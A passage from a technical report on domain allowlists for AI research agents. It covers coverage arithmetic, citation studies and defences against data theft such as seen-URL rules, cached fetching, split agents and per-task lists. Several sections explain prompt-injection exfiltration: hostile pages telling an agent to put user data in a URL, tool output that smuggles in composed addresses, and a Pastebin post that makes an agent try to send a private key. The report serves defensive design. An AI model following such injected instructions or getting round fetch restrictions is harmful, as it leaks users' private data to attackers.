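| Domains that hold the five pages | All five reachable ($c=0.8$) | At least one reachable ($c=0.3$) |
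|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 83% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% |

Clustering therefore helps an agent that needs every page and hurts one that needs any of them.

AI search systems seem to spread their citations fairly widely across domains. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages on 15.2 domains per prompt, and Perplexity cited 10.0 pages on 8.4 domains. But an allowlist can still block several of a task's sources at once, because administrators often leave out whole types of site. If the list has no newspapers, an agent that finds five newspaper articles can't fetch any of them.

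Coverage also varies between tasks. Suppose half of a department's tasks have a coverage of 1 and the other half 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but the agent can reach all five pages in 54% of tasks instead of 33%. All the failures are in the second half, where the chance of reaching all five pages is only 8%, so the people who work on those subjects would find the agent nearly useless for questions that need five pages.

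### What a longer list adds

An administrator can raise coverage by adding domains, but each addition tends to help less than the one before. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose agents use a million domains, and use falls off as 1/rank, so the second most popular domain gets half as many visits as the first and the tenth gets a tenth as many. A list of the top $n$ domains then covers

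$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n}1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000{,}000}1/r}\approx\frac{\ln n+0.58}{14.39}.$$

The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to five pages on separate domains.

| Domains on the list | Coverage | All five reachable | At least one of five reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.03% | 68% |
| 100 | 36% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 4% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 15% | 99.7% |
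| 100,000 | 84% | 42% | 99.99% |

Each tenfold increase in the allowlist's length adds 16 percentage points of coverage, so the 100th domain adds about 0.07 points and the 10,000th about 0.0007. Yet the administrator has to vet both with equal care, and each gives an attacker one more host to try. A list of 100 well-chosen domains might be enough for questions that any of several pages can answer, but even 100,000 domains would fail more often than not on questions that need five particular pages.

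### How concentrated the cited domains are

Several studies help show whether the illustration is realistic by counting the domains that AI search systems cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 English-language questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 7,675 domains, nearly 11 for every question. About 59% of the domains received only one citation, so a list long enough to include them all would consist mostly of domains cited only once.

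*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 people. Its figures cover the pages that searches returned, whereas *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) counted citations. The table compares these studies with the 1/rank illustration's prediction for a list of the same length.

| Study | Most used domains | Measured share | Share under 1/rank |
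|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Top 10 for ChatGPT | 21.3% of search results | 20% |
| Amani and colleagues | Top 10 for Grok | 32.3% of search results | 20% |
| *Scoring With the Engine* | Top 10 for each of four engines | 28.6–33.8% of citations | 20% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Top 25 for four engines combined | 23.8% of citations | 27% |
| *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* | Top 200 | 32.6% of citations | 41% |

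The illustration is roughly right for short lists but may be too optimistic for longer ones. The measured shares are also a best case, because the researchers identified the top domains after counting, while an administrator has to choose them in advance.

Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results in ChatGPT and Grok, so adding them to the allowlist is the easiest way to gain coverage. It can also be the least safe, because anyone can post on either site. Both do badly on the questions an administrator should ask before adding a domain.

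These counts don't measure coverage directly, because a system's citations may include pages it didn't need and leave out some it did. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 43 search results per prompt and cited 13% of all the results.

### Sources outside the most visited sites

AI search systems often cite sites far down public popularity rankings, so an administrator who starts an allowlist from such a ranking may leave out sites these systems would cite. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to ordinary Google search and five AI search systems, then checked the results against Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity.

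For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, 34% of the cited domains were among the 1,000 most visited and 85% were among the top million. For GPT-4o with an optional search tool, the figures were 35% and 81%. Ordinary Google results came from popular domains slightly more often, at 38% and 89%. If 85% of the pages an agent needs are on the million most visited domains, an allowlist of those domains would let it open all five pages needed for a task only 44% of the time, assuming the pages are independent of each other.

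*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only about 28% of its sources were among the top 1,000 sites, compared with 37.8% for ordinary Google search and 36.5% for AI Overviews. Both studies used models that are now old, so the percentages may have changed.

A list that suits one product may also fit another badly. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in ChatGPT and Grok but absent from the results Claude received. In *Scoring With the Engine*, 317 of 356 domains appeared in only one of four engines, though the sample was small. A company that builds its list from ChatGPT's logs and then switches to Claude may therefore have to rebuild it.

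The sources also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages that AI Overviews cited appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Some of the new pages were probably on the same domains as the old ones, so a list of domains would go out of date more slowly than a list of pages. Even so, the pages an agent fetched last quarter are a poor guide to what it will need next.

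### How restricted sources affect answers

No published experiment seems to have compared the quality of a research agent's answers with and without an enforced domain allowlist. The nearest evidence comes from tests of related restrictions.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union before a national referendum. A Gemini-based system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five reviewers with relevant training judged 449 of the answers.

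The reviewers found that the web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, against 48.5% for the curated collection. Of the 179 questions for which they reviewed both versions, the web version answered 82 that the curated one didn't, and the curated version answered eight that the web one didn't. These gaps probably overstate how much an allowlist would reduce the number of questions answered, because the collection's articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and an allowlist admits current pages. The curated system did report that its material was insufficient in 87% of the evaluations where it didn't answer the question.

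The researchers also tested a prompt that told the model to prefer a list of trusted domains, without enforcing the list. The share of citations on listed domains rose from 12% to 21%. Enforcing the list would still have blocked about four in five of the pages the model cited. If the model had been refused pages, it might have looked harder for ones it could open, so the loss to the answers could have been smaller than this suggests.

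More searching doesn't necessarily make up for missing evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tested four agents on up to 200 difficult questions on the open web and used another model to judge whether each agent had found enough facts. Across the agents, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the share of questions for which the agent had enough facts ($r=0.99$), but only weakly with the number of tool calls ($r=0.12$). Failure to find enough evidence accounted for 68–88% of the errors. Correlations across four agents are weak evidence, and the study didn't restrict the agents' domains. Still, an allowlist limits the evidence an agent can find, and finding enough evidence seemed to be what separated the good agents from the bad ones.

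### Which sources a list leaves out

Missing pages do more harm when they are all of one kind. An allowlist can easily favour large institutions, because administrators can name them most easily and they look safest. Among the 25 most-cited domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's count, government sites received 33% of the citations and Wikipedia 15%, while news organisations hardly appeared. An allowlist of those 25 domains would give an agent plenty of official guidance but little reporting on whether people follow it.

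Local and new sources are harder to anticipate. In the Icelandic study, the most cited domain was `esbvaktin.is`, a fact-checking project about the referendum built by a doctoral student. Someone writing a general list before the campaign would probably have missed it, and few administrators outside Iceland would know it. Reviewers objected to 10% of the citations to it, compared with more than half for the worst performer, a tabloid-style site, so leaving it out would have removed one of the better sources.

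Allowlists can also exclude sources by language. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), about 76% of the source domains ChatGPT cited had English titles, while 96% of those cited by Qwen, a Chinese system, had Chinese titles. An English-only list would therefore exclude up to a quarter of ChatGPT's sources and nearly all of Qwen's. The differences may partly reflect the languages of the questions, but that makes an English-only list worse for someone who asks about China in Chinese.

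Unlisted domains can severely weaken a comparison between countries. Suppose an agent needs one page from each of five countries, and the allowlist's coverage is 0.9 for four of them and 0.2 for the fifth. The agent can reach all five pages only 13% of the time, and the missing page will usually be the fifth country's. If the agent fills the gap with an international body's publications about that country, the report may look complete but give outsiders' views in place of local evidence.

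The open web has biases too. None of the 287 web answers in the Icelandic service cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. An allowlist for fetches wouldn't correct this, since it can only remove pages from what the search tool finds. A domain filter on the search might, because the tool would then look for the best pages within the listed sites. However, Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body answering questions about a contested vote.

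### Questions that suit a narrow list

For some questions, an allowlist mostly excludes pages the agent is better off without. The Icelandic reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. When the curated system answered, reviewers judged 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. Its sources were also relevant more often (78%, compared with 65%). The curated system had declined many questions it couldn't answer, so some of its advantage may come from easier questions.

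A narrow list can also exclude a lot of AI-generated text. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the cited pages they could retrieve and classified about 16% as AI-generated. The 25 most cited domains received nearly a quarter of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the pages classified as AI-generated. AI-generated text isn't always wrong, but a hospital might reasonably want its agent to avoid relying on it.

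In medicine, one authority sometimes has nearly all the information needed to answer a question. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* tested models on infection-control questions with and without a restriction to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GPT-4's accuracy was 97.9% with the restriction and 98.9% without it. The restriction did little harm, but GPT-4 was already too accurate for it to help much.

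Internal questions are the safest case, because a company knows where it keeps its policies and can list all those hosts. For legal questions, an agent can find a statute and the judgments about it on official sites, but law firms and trade bodies may be the only sources that describe how a regulator applies the statute in practice.

A list for one subject can also be much shorter than a general list. Search Engine Land reported an analysis by the consultant Kevin Indig in which 30 domains received 67% of ChatGPT's citations on product-comparison topics. Under the 1/rank illustration, a general list of 30 domains would cover about 28%. But even with 67% coverage, an agent that needs five particular pages on separate domains has only a 14% chance of reaching all of them.

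Whether a narrow allowlist is suitable can depend on how the question is worded. The five medical sites in OpenAI's example filter should work well for questions about semaglutide's approved uses, but they would probably be much less help with questions about its price in Brazil or patients' allegations in lawsuits against its maker.

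## Ways to keep research working without opening every domain

An organisation whose research doesn't suit a narrow list could allow every host, but this often opens more than the fetch tool. In Claude Desktop, setting the egress list to an asterisk also lets the agent's sandboxed shell contact the whole internet, according to Anthropic (2 December 2026). Of seven less drastic measures, some limit what a request can carry instead of where it can go, and others keep private data away from the agent making the request.

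### Filtering searches with the fetch list

Giving the search tool the same domain list as the fetch tool stops the agent from wasting searches on pages it can't open, though it doesn't give the agent access to any more pages. In the session about incident reporting, six of the ten results were on unlisted domains. With a matching filter, the search service could have returned other pages from the listed sites instead, perhaps including a later notice about the exemption.

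A company that uses Claude Desktop with its own search server can add the filter to that server, which then drops every result on an unlisted host before it replies.

The disadvantage is that nobody notices the missing sources. In the same session, the filter would have removed the law firm's snippet, which was the agent's only hint that the draft guidance had changed.

A company's search server could instead return results from unlisted domains, with a note in each of their snippets that the agent can't open the page. Anthropic doesn't describe such a label, but the snippet field accepts ordinary text. On the Claude API, a developer could run one unfiltered search per question and record which domains the allowlist excludes.

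### Asking the user about each new domain

Claude Code's sandbox prompts the user for approval the first time a shell command needs a new domain, according to Anthropic (2 June 2026). This lets the user open any site without waiting for an administrator. If the user approves a domain permanently, later commands, including ones that upload data, can contact it without another prompt.

Most people can't tell from an unfamiliar hostname whether an attacker could read data sent to that site. OpenAI's check for outgoing conversation data, described earlier, gives users an easier decision because it can show them the information the agent is about to send. According to OpenAI, the check covers both searches and page visits in ChatGPT's deep research feature.

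Research can produce many approval prompts. *Scoring With the Engine* found that ChatGPT cited an average of about 15 domains per question. If none of them were on the allowlist, the agent would interrupt the user about 15 times, not counting prompts for pages it opened but didn't cite. Remembering the user's answers would help less than in software projects, because research keeps leading to new sites.

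OpenAI plausibly argues that people click through frequent warnings, but gives no measurements, so it's unclear how many prompts a person can answer carefully.

Some prompts also give the user no useful information. In *Auto-Run network access sandbox.json + Defaults seems to not be working*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a version from May 2026, a user found that Cursor asked for approval to run `curl apache.org` even though `apache.org` was on its default list. A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff explained that the model requests general network access without naming a domain, and that the domain filter checks the request only after Cursor has decided whether to prompt the user. One suggested workaround was to allow all network access inside the sandbox, so a user who gets tired of approving sites already on the list may end up without an allowlist.

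A second model can answer some of the approval prompts instead of the user. For its own staff, OpenAI (May 2026) uses a reviewing agent that receives the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. This reduces interruptions, but the recent context may include text from a hostile page. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removes such text before passing the context to the reviewer.

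In an unattended run, the software has to approve the request, refuse it or wait. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an uncertain request for the user to answer and blocks it if a time limit passes first. A scheduled task in Claude Desktop may instead skip the fetch and continue, as described earlier. For a research task that runs overnight, it might be better to save the refused addresses, let someone review them together in the morning, and repeat only the questions they affect.

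### Fetching only addresses the agent has seen

Anthropic's fetch tool can open only URLs that already appear in the conversation. A developer who relies on this rule can leave out the domain allowlist, and the agent can then open pages that its search tool finds on almost any site.

Refusing to fetch addresses that the agent composed hinders the usual way of stealing data through a page request. Suppose a hostile page tells the agent to add the user's employer to the end of `https://attacker.example/log?employer=`. The attacker doesn't know the employer, so he can't write the complete address on his page. The agent would have to compose it, and the tool would refuse to fetch it.

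Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, sets out which appearances count (10 November 2026).

| Where the address has appeared | Can the tool fetch it? |
|---|---|
| A user message | Yes |
| The result of an earlier web search or fetch | Yes |
| The result of a tool that the developer runs | Yes, by default |
| Only Claude's own output | No |
| Only the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions | No |
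| Only the result of another tool on Anthropic's servers, such as code execution or the MCP connector | No |

A developer who wants the agent to read a page named in the system prompt has to repeat the address in a user message. The November documentation adds an error code for this rule, `url_not_in_prior_context`, which was not in the June list, so developers can now distinguish these refusals from domain refusals.

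The rule has weak points because untrusted text can bring addresses into the conversation. When the tool launched in September 2025, Willison pointed out in *Claude API* that developers often paste untrusted content into the user message, such as an email they want Claude to summarise. Any address in the email then counts as seen. Tool results can also contain untrusted text.

Tools that repeat what Claude wrote are a more serious problem. If Claude runs a program that prints an address, the address appears in the tool's result, and by default the fetch tool accepts it. A hijacked agent could therefore make up an address and get the fetch tool to accept it, even if the sandbox that ran the program had no network access. Error messages that quote Claude's input have the same effect.

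Developers can prevent this with a setting called `url_sources`. It can exclude results from all the developer's own tools or only from named ones, as well as user messages or earlier search and fetch results. Listing the accepted tools is safer than listing the excluded ones, because with an exclusion list, any tool added later counts as a source until someone excludes it.

The tool also refuses URLs that appear to contain a password or an API key, unless the credential was in the system prompt or the text of a user message. This protects a key that Claude found in a file, but presumably not a diagnosis or a home address, because neither looks like a credential.

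In June 2026, Anthropic warned that the tool still carried a risk and recommended using it only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. If data theft is a concern, it suggested turning the tool off, capping the number of fetches or restricting the domains. The November page omits this warning, but the rule still accepts addresses from several untrusted sources by default.

Willison tested the consumer Claude app in 2025 and found that its fetch tool would not fetch addresses that Claude had composed. He concluded that nobody could use the tool to steal data, which was probably too optimistic, given Ayush Paul's later attack.

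### Reading saved copies and known addresses

A service can also check an address against its own index of public web addresses. OpenAI described this approach in January 2026. Its crawler, a program that finds and records public pages, builds the index without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the exact address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain the user's data, so the agent can load it automatically.

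If the address isn't in the index, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user before opening the address. A research agent can therefore read most established public pages without a list of trusted domains. It is more likely to have trouble with new pages and with addresses that contain search terms, such as a result page from a court database.

Even when the agent fetches only indexed addresses, the site can see which page it requested. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that some information can still leak under this rule, and reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this.

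Serving a saved copy of a page removes the live request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits browsing to cached content, so that no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's internal Codex configuration also has a cached-only search rule, which, according to a comment in the file, ensures that pages come from OpenAI's cache.

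A cache prevents leaks only if the service never contacts the site when a page is missing from the cache. Anthropic's fetch tool keeps a cache to save time, but this doesn't prevent leaks, because the tool still requests pages it hasn't stored and developers can tell it to ignore the cache.

Saved copies can be old or missing. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* (3 December 2026), search results in this mode may be "limited, unavailable, or stale". An old copy hardly matters for a judgment from 2015, but it could lead to a wrong answer about guidance that a regulator changed last week. An answer based on saved copies should give the date of each copy, if the tool reports it.

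Lockdown Mode as a whole is poorly suited to research because it also disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads for data analysis. OpenAI designed it for a small group of people with high security needs, such as executives at prominent organisations. It doesn't change network access in Codex, so a company has to restrict Codex separately.

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft. A saved page can still contain injected instructions, and connected apps may let the agent send data another way. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically turn off every app. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions that change something in an app unless they can confirm an attacker couldn't see the result.

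People with personal ChatGPT accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which lets them keep public research separate from sensitive work. But the mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so an unprotected chat might still have access to private facts saved from earlier conversations.

### Fetching through the organisation's own server

Claude Desktop lets a company replace the built-in fetch tool with a tool on its own MCP server. The administrator adds a setting such as `"replacesBuiltinTools": { "WebFetch": "fetch_page" }` to the server's entry. When Claude requests a page, the server receives the full `https` address and returns the page's text. The replacement appears to Claude and the user as the usual fetch tool.

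According to Anthropic's December documentation, the egress list doesn't limit these fetches, even if it is unset or empty. An administrator can therefore keep the list short for the agent's shell and still let the agent read widely. The built-in tool in Cowork and Chat doesn't allow this, because every domain an administrator opens for reading is also open to the shell.

Because the server receives the full address, the company can apply rules that a hostname filter can't. For instance, it could:

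- reject addresses with unusually long query strings
- keep its own index of public addresses and refuse all others
- save each page and answer repeated requests from the copy
- use a different list for each department
- return an error that names the blocked host, so the agent can report it accurately

The company has to write and maintain these rules itself. A server that fetches any address it receives protects less than the egress list it replaced, because a hijacked agent can send data to any site by putting it in the URL's query string.

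If the company's network permits it, the server can also reach private addresses, so a hijacked agent might use the server to read an internal website that the user's laptop couldn't open. The server should refuse private addresses after looking up the hostname, and repeat the check for every redirect.

If the replacement server is disconnected, Anthropic's app doesn't request pages directly, so a fault stops research instead of bypassing the company's rules. But older versions may ignore the setting and fetch pages themselves. Adding `WebFetch` to the list of disabled tools prevents that, and sessions that use the company's server still keep their fetch tool.

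If the administrator later deletes the replacement setting to turn fetching off but leaves the server connected, Claude can still call the server's fetch tool like any other MCP tool.

### Separating the reader from the private data

An organisation can give one agent access to the open web and another access to its private files. OpenAI's advice to split research into two requests, described earlier, is a simple version of this. The web agent can open any page because it has no private data to leak. How safe this is depends on what the agents can send each other.

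A question from the private agent to the web agent can carry a secret. The safest arrangement is for the user to write the question before either agent reads the files, and for the private agent to send nothing back. If the private agent needs to ask follow-up questions, the company could let it choose only from a fixed set. Each choice among $N$ questions reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so $q$ choices reveal at most

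$$q\log_2 N.$$

If an agent chooses from a fixed set of 16 questions, each choice reveals at most 4 bits. Ten choices could reveal 40 bits, slightly more than eight random lowercase letters contain. A fixed set therefore works best with a limit on how many questions the agent can ask.

The web agent's report can also carry injected instructions, because the web agent may have read a hostile page. For facts that fit into a form, a program outside both models can check the report before it passes it on. In a comparison of reporting rules in five countries, the form might have these fields:

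| Field | What the program accepts | Does the private agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Country | One of five names | Yes |
| Deadline | A whole number of hours | Yes |
| Staff threshold | A whole number, or "none" | Yes |
| Date of the guidance | A date | Yes |
| Source address and quotation | Text up to a fixed length | No, only the person who checks the answer |

A hostile page could still make the web agent report the wrong deadline, but it couldn't instruct the private agent to upload a file, because the private agent receives only a number. A person can catch the error by comparing the number with the quotation.

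A form is too restrictive when the analysis needs whole documents. In that case, the private agent can receive the full text if it has no way to send anything out, including through searches, connected apps and links that the user's interface loads automatically. Injected instructions could still distort its analysis or damage its files, but they couldn't make it leak data.

The two agents also have to run in separate environments, and starting a second agent inside the same program may not be enough. In Claude Code, for example, subagents (additional agents that handle part of a task) use the same sandbox configuration as the main session, according to Anthropic's June documentation, so a web-reading subagent could run commands that read the same private files. Shared memory, folders or browser logins would also defeat the separation.

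*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a related design for Google's browser agent. One model reads web pages and plans each action. A second model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. The critic has less information than OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex, which receives the recent context, but it is harder to manipulate.

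Parker names two earlier ideas as partial inspiration: the dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, and CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Zhao and colleagues object that CaMeL doesn't work for open-ended agents that choose their tool calls during the task. Research agents often work this way, because they use what they read on one page to choose the next search.

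### Writing a list for each task

A general allowlist has to cover every task, so it gives most tasks access to sites they don't need. Software can instead write a short list for each task. For research, it is hard to decide when to write the list, because nobody knows all the domains the task will need before the first search, and an attacker's page may influence the list afterward.

ClawGuard writes the allowlist before the agent uses any tool. The model drafts rules for domains, files and commands from the user's request alone. The user can review and change the draft, but can't override the organisation's prohibitions. ClawGuard then checks every tool call. It blocks the call if any part matches a prohibition, and prompts the user if any part matches no rule.

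In Zhao and colleagues' example, a user asks for a summary of three blog posts at an address on `pastebin.com`. ClawGuard allows access to that address and to one folder for the finished summary, and prohibits shell commands. The third post contains instructions to send a private key to another site. The agent tries to follow them, but ClawGuard blocks the command and the agent finishes the summary. OpenAI's internal configuration, by contrast, permanently blocks `pastebin.com`. A per-task allowlist can be more permissive because it applies only to the user's current request.

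In tests, the system stopped many more attacks when the hostile instructions were in the agent's tools or its skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work. The figures are averages across five models.

| Benchmark | Attacks stopped without ClawGuard | Attacks stopped with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | 75.86% | 94.21% |

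ClawGuard had less room to improve results on three benchmarks with hostile instructions in web pages and other content. Every model already stopped at least 92.78% of these attacks without it. With ClawGuard, DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped between 99.08% and 100%, depending on the benchmark. The 100% reported for every model in the paper's introduction doesn't match its results table. Task Shield, an earlier defence that checks whether each action serves the user's request, did about as well on these attacks.

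These results are for the whole system, including its file rules and filter for secrets, so they don't show how much the domain list contributed. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and nobody appears to have redesigned them to get around ClawGuard. Zhao and colleagues say the system didn't compromise the agents' usefulness on tasks involving operating systems, the web and code.

A list drafted in advance works well when the user names the site, as in the Pastebin example. For the question about incident reporting, the model could probably have guessed the regulator's site but not the law firm's. Each site it fails to guess leads to a prompt, so open-ended research runs into the same problems as asking about each new domain. In the security tests, the researchers had ClawGuard refuse every request that would have needed approval. In an unattended research run, that setting would limit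 the agent to the domains the model had guessed.

Chrome's design lets its allowlists, which Parker calls Agent Origin Sets, grow during the task. An origin is roughly a site's hostname plus its protocol and port. The agent can only read pages from one set of origins, but it can read and act on pages from a second set, for example by clicking or typing. When the agent wants to visit a new origin, a version of the critic checks whether it is relevant to the task. The critic doesn't see untrusted web content, so text on a page can't persuade it to include that page.

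The separate sets suit research because the agent needs to read many sites but rarely needs to type into any of them. Chrome also requires any URL the model writes to be a known public one, which makes it harder to hide data in a page request. However, Parker says the first version tracked only the set of origins where the agent could both read and act. He gives no results, so it isn't clear how often the critic rejects useful sources or accepts harmful ones.

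*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) combines a list of allowed domains for the task with a limit on HTTP methods. It classifies the user's goal as read-only or read-write. If the goal is read-only, such as a summary, it blocks methods that change something, such as POST and DELETE, even on allowed domains. The check intercepts two functions that scripts use to send requests. Browsers can load images without those functions, so the check probably wouldn't catch data sent in an image's address.

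A task-specific allowlist can also apply to parts of a page. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, note that even harmless sites mix trusted text with reviews, comments and advertisements from strangers. Their system labels the parts of a page, hides some of them and restricts what the agent can do. Because the system must analyse text that an attacker may have written, its labels can only reduce the agent's privileges, and the design limits the effects of a wrong label. Villa and Tan report that the system substantially reduced successful attacks, including attacks tailored to it, without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.

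*Building Browser Agents* takes the stricter position that security decisions shouldn't depend on a language model at all. ClawGuard and Chrome enforce their lists in code, but models help decide what goes on them. For an agent with one fixed job, such as copying sales records between two systems, a person can write the whole list, so the stricter position makes sense. Research seems to require some judgment about relevance, so it is probably more realistic to keep hostile text away from whatever makes that judgment.

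### Choosing measures for two kinds of task

The table compares the seven measures and applies them to a literature review that uses only public material and an analysis of confidential files.

| Measure | Access it restores | Main remaining risk | Public literature review | Confidential files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list for search and fetch | None, but every search result is on a listed domain | Nobody notices the missing sources | Poor fit | Useful only for the public part of the work |
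| Approval for each new domain | Any site the user approves | Careless approval, and nobody to ask in unattended runs | Too many interruptions | Useful for rare exceptions if the user can see the data |
| Seen-URL rule | Pages found by search, on nearly any domain | Tool results that repeat an address the agent wrote | Good fit | Not enough alone |
| Saved copies | Pages in the cache, without a live request | Old or missing pages, and hostile text | Good for older material | Good, but search terms still reach the search service |
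| The organisation's own fetch server | Whatever the server allows | Mistakes in the company's own rules | Good fit for a large organisation | Good with strict rules |
| Separate agents | The open web for one agent | Secrets or instructions in the hand-over | Unnecessary | Best fit if the public questions don't depend on the files |
| A list for each task | Sites that seem relevant to the task | Useful sites the model didn't foresee | Good only if the list can grow | Useful as an extra limit |

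For the literature review, the agent should run without private files, connected accounts or saved memory. The agent then has little data worth stealing, and a missing source can do more harm than an unfamiliar domain. If the review needs 60 papers, an allowlist with 80% coverage would block 12 of them on average. A fetch tool with the seen-URL rule and no domain list would avoid those refusals. The agent's shell can keep a short domain allowlist, since the shell doesn't need to contact publishers for the agent to read papers.

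Saved copies are usually adequate for published papers, but the agent should check the live web for retractions and new versions. If a literature review is for an unpublished invention, the search terms may be confidential even though the papers are public, so the researcher should choose a search service they trust with the idea.

The second case might be a company that wants to compare its incident reports with the rules in five countries. A web agent can collect the rules and return them in the form described earlier. After a person checks the numbers, a second agent can compare the rules with the reports. In Claude Desktop, the administrator would remove both web tools from the second agent and explicitly set an empty egress list.

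That configuration still leaves the openings described earlier: plugins, connected MCP servers and, in Code sessions on Windows, shell commands without a sandbox. The model provider also receives whatever the agent reads, so the company has to trust the provider with the reports.

If the second agent finds an incident in a sixth country, it can stop and report that it needs that country's rule. A person can then ask the web agent for the rule without mentioning the incident. This doesn't work when the search has to describe confidential facts, as in the lawyer's search for precedents. The firm could avoid outside requests by keeping a search index and saved judgments on its own network. Without them, the lawyer has to decide which facts can appear in the query.
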